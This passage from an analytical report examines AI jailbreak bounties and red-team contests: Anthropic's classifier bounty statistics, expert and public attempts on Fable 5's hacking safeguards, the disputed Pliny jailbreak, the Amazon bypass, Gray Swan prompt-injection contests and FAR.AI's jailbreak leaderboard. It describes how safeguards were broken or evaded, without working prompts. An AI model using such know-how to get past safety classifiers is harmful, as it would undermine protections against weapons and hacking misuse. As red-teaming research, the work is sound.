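
Legal protection is also incomplete. Anthropic's promise not to sue is part of a policy that covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, so it may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak outside an official program. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. A well-meaning outsider who repeatedly triggers the classifiers looks just like the suspicious users Anthropic says it could investigate.

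Researchers may publish their security bounty findings, but Anthropic asks them to coordinate the timing and not to disclose anything, even the flaw's existence, until it confirms in writing. This is close to normal practice for software, where the company gets time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. The same approach would suit many jailbreaks if the most dangerous details were withheld permanently.

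Under the same rules, researchers must go no further than necessary to prove that a flaw exists, and must not intentionally access stored communications. This protects customers, but a researcher who stops there can't show how far a real intruder would get, and may earn only a small reward. When another company has to fix the flaw, as might happen with third-party software, Anthropic's rules provide for a discretionary $100 reward. A company that wants deeper testing can bring in a security firm instead. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from one such firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to test the company's defenses alongside its staff.

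## What the results show about model safety

Anthropic uses bounty results as evidence that a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it assesses the most serious risks from its models, including help with chemical and biological weapons. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to help people make known weapons of these kinds. It judges, less confidently than for earlier models, that the model falls short of the threshold for helping to make new ones. Anthropic therefore needs classifiers that block weapons questions, and its CBRN bounties provide evidence that they work.

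Anthropic assesses hacking under a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Fable 5's underlying model fell into the lower of the framework's two risk tiers, but it was so good at hacking that Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Anthropic says testing those safeguards was essential to showing that Fable 5 was safe enough for general release. Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is a much weaker claim than saying nobody can break them.

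### Anthropic's bounties from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 private bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which probably made it harder to break but would have made it annoying to use. The February 2025 demo used a more permissive version, and one team beat it with a universal jailbreak.

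In a January 2026 post about its next classifiers, Anthropic wrote that one universal jailbreak had been found in a "bug bounty program". It almost certainly meant the public demo, because the private bounty had produced none.

Anthropic's accompanying paper covers bounty tests of four classifier systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants tried to make the systems answer eight CBRN questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that got this level of detail on all eight.

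| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads inputs and outputs together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two stages, with a cheap first check and a stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
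| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is the best record of the four, but it rests on very few events. If the final version were no better than the two-stage system, there would still be about a 48% chance of seeing one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts. Even at the earlier design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not quite true. The results are consistent with steady improvement. The last step made the system much cheaper to run, but the results can't show that it also made the system harder to break.

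The results for the two-stage system show that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the system without finding one, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty later found some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final version has a different design and may well be stronger. No universal jailbreak was found in it either, but it was tested with about a third as many attempts.

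### How much a null result proves

The 2024 bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of testing. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, this result puts an upper limit on that rate of about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. At a rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). For one per 1,000 hours over 3,000 hours, that is e^(−3), or about 5%, so at any higher rate the bounty would have had a better than 95% chance of producing at least one. Dividing three by the number of hours gives the same limit, which is about one per 580 hours for the 1,736 hours spent on the final classifiers.

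Even taken at face value, a cap of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours isn't very comforting. At that rate, a hundred people each working 40 hours a week would find about four every week. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 hours of testing is too little to establish that.

The calculation also treats all hours as equal, which they clearly aren't. The 183 participants in 2024 averaged about 16 hours each. The four universal jailbreaks of the earlier design in the table took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates, and the one for the second system took 100. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of learning and refinement, 183 people who each stop after 16 hours may never find it, while 30 people who each work for 100 hours might find several. Some participants surely worked much longer than the average, so we can't infer much from total hours without knowing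 how they were distributed.

The other assumption is that future attackers will resemble the testers. A bounty participant has good reason to stop once the likely reward no longer justifies the time, but a government or criminal group may have more to gain and more people working on the attack. However, for the later systems, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, an advantage real attackers wouldn't have. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

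A null result also applies only to the setup that testers attacked. While developing the new classifiers, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, so a classifier that withstands attacks in one product can fail in another because of how engineers integrated it.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and Gray Swan began two bounties on Fable 5's hacking safeguards before its launch on June 9, 2026. The widely reported 100,000 attempts came from the public bounty, in which entrants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards. Anthropic estimated the effort at 1,000 hours, based on the number of attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones in the set.

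Only the private bounty used Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. By the same rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about one in 670 submissions. The private bounty was so hard that Anthropic continued it as red teaming paid by the hour, partly to keep participants engaged. People apparently lose motivation when nobody can win the reward, which is a problem for using bounties to test very strong safeguards.

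Anthropic disclosed other limits of these tests. Entrants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do this. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

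Invited experts got further. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time they took does not show how Fable 5 compares with other models. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, used Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Two other firms did not complete any of the tasks they tried.

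These results are not directly comparable with those from the bounties, where entrants had to get the model to finish entire tasks. Still, experts seem to have revealed more in a few days than the public did in 100,000 attempts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it already knew that narrow jailbreaks existed and that the UK institute was still working on a broader one.

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have got past the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also argued that Pliny had got past the model's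 own refusals but not the separate classifiers, which guard against the worst dangers.

The claim remains disputed. Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, and SecurityWeek reported no independent test. The two sides may partly have been using "jailbreak" differently, since Pliny counted any evasion of a refusal and Anthropic counted only serious help with something dangerous. The bounty required a completed hacking task, so screenshots of general information would have earned nothing even if genuine.

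Much more is established about the Amazon report that led to the US export controls. Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model for vetted partners that has fewer safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user. The government let a set of US organizations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

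It is unclear how much the bypass mattered. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, matched Amazon's exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". These claims make the bypass look minor, but both come from Anthropic.

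On June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the episode didn't refute the bounty result. But the bounties mainly tested for universal jailbreaks, and the government acted over a narrow one. The public bounty had already found two narrow jailbreaks. Finding no universal jailbreak was therefore little help in predicting whether the launch would go smoothly.

### Contests in which every model fails

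Gray Swan's contests on AI agents have produced no null results. In the 2025 contest, entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and broke every one. The success rate ranged from 1.47% of attempts on the most resistant model to 6.49% on the least resistant. Those models are now old, but the results show that a low success rate can be misleading, since even the most resistant model was broken.

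If each attempt independently has a 1.47% chance of success, an attacker has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 6.49%, success within 100 tries is almost certain. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker's results depend on how good their method is. The average also combines easy targets with hard ones. Still, a 1.47% success rate is far too high for a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day.

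This rate is nearly 3,000 times the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's final classifiers, but the tests were too different for a direct comparison. A Gray Swan entrant needed to make an agent break one rule, while Anthropic's participants had to get detailed answers to at least six weapons questions despite safeguards built for that subject. The results suggest that companies can defend a narrow topic much better than they can make an agent follow all of its instructions.

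The UK AI Security Institute helped pay for the 2025 contest and heard the appeals. It sells no models, so it has less reason than a company to reject an embarrassing entry. This makes the contest's counts somewhat more credible than a company's grading of attacks on its own product.

A later Gray Swan contest covered only indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. Failure rates varied sharply, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. Companies therefore have a reason to care about bounties on their competitors' most robust models, because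 attacks that succeed there may well work on their own.

CAISI worked on the study with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies. It contributed to the analysis method and will receive contest data, including the participants' attack strategies, to improve its own tests.

Gray Swan also tests new models with attacks from its contests and publishes the scores. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Contest sponsors have seen many of the past attacks, so some of their models may do better against reused attacks than against a person inventing new ones.

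### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

OpenAI's biology bounties are hard to use as evidence for or against the safety of its models because their results are unpublished. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests give a better idea of how OpenAI's safeguards compare with other companies'. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500. The test requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

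| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower limit calculated from a search that found nothing. It applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit, and someone with a better method might pay much less.

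Timm and colleagues chose all their attacks in advance and tested only ordinary chat. They left out methods that adjust to a model's replies, which can be especially effective against strong safeguards. Their automated grader also missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score below 70% and miss the cutoff. These limits make the two zeros less impressive, but they can hardly explain the gap between zero and 385.

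The comparison can't show whether bounties made the models safer, because four models are far too few to separate the effect of a bounty from everything else the companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay for universal jailbreaks, did well, and Google, which refuses to pay for them, did badly. But Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, chose to block many more innocent requests than in any earlier launch, and invited governments and specialist firms to attack the model. A company that cares enough about jailbreaks to pay for them will probably do these things as well, and any of them could account for the result. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses. It had also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the comparison, which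 may have helped Anthropic prepare for attacks of this kind.

Isolating the effect of bounties would require comparing similar companies with and without them, or following one company that started a bounty and changed little else. The closest available comparison is between Anthropic's successive classifiers. Testing exposed two broad kinds of weakness in the earlier design, and Anthropic redesigned the system to address them. Testers then found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three later systems, less than half the earlier rate. This suggests that Anthropic learned something useful from the attacks, though it might have learned the same from salaried red teamers.
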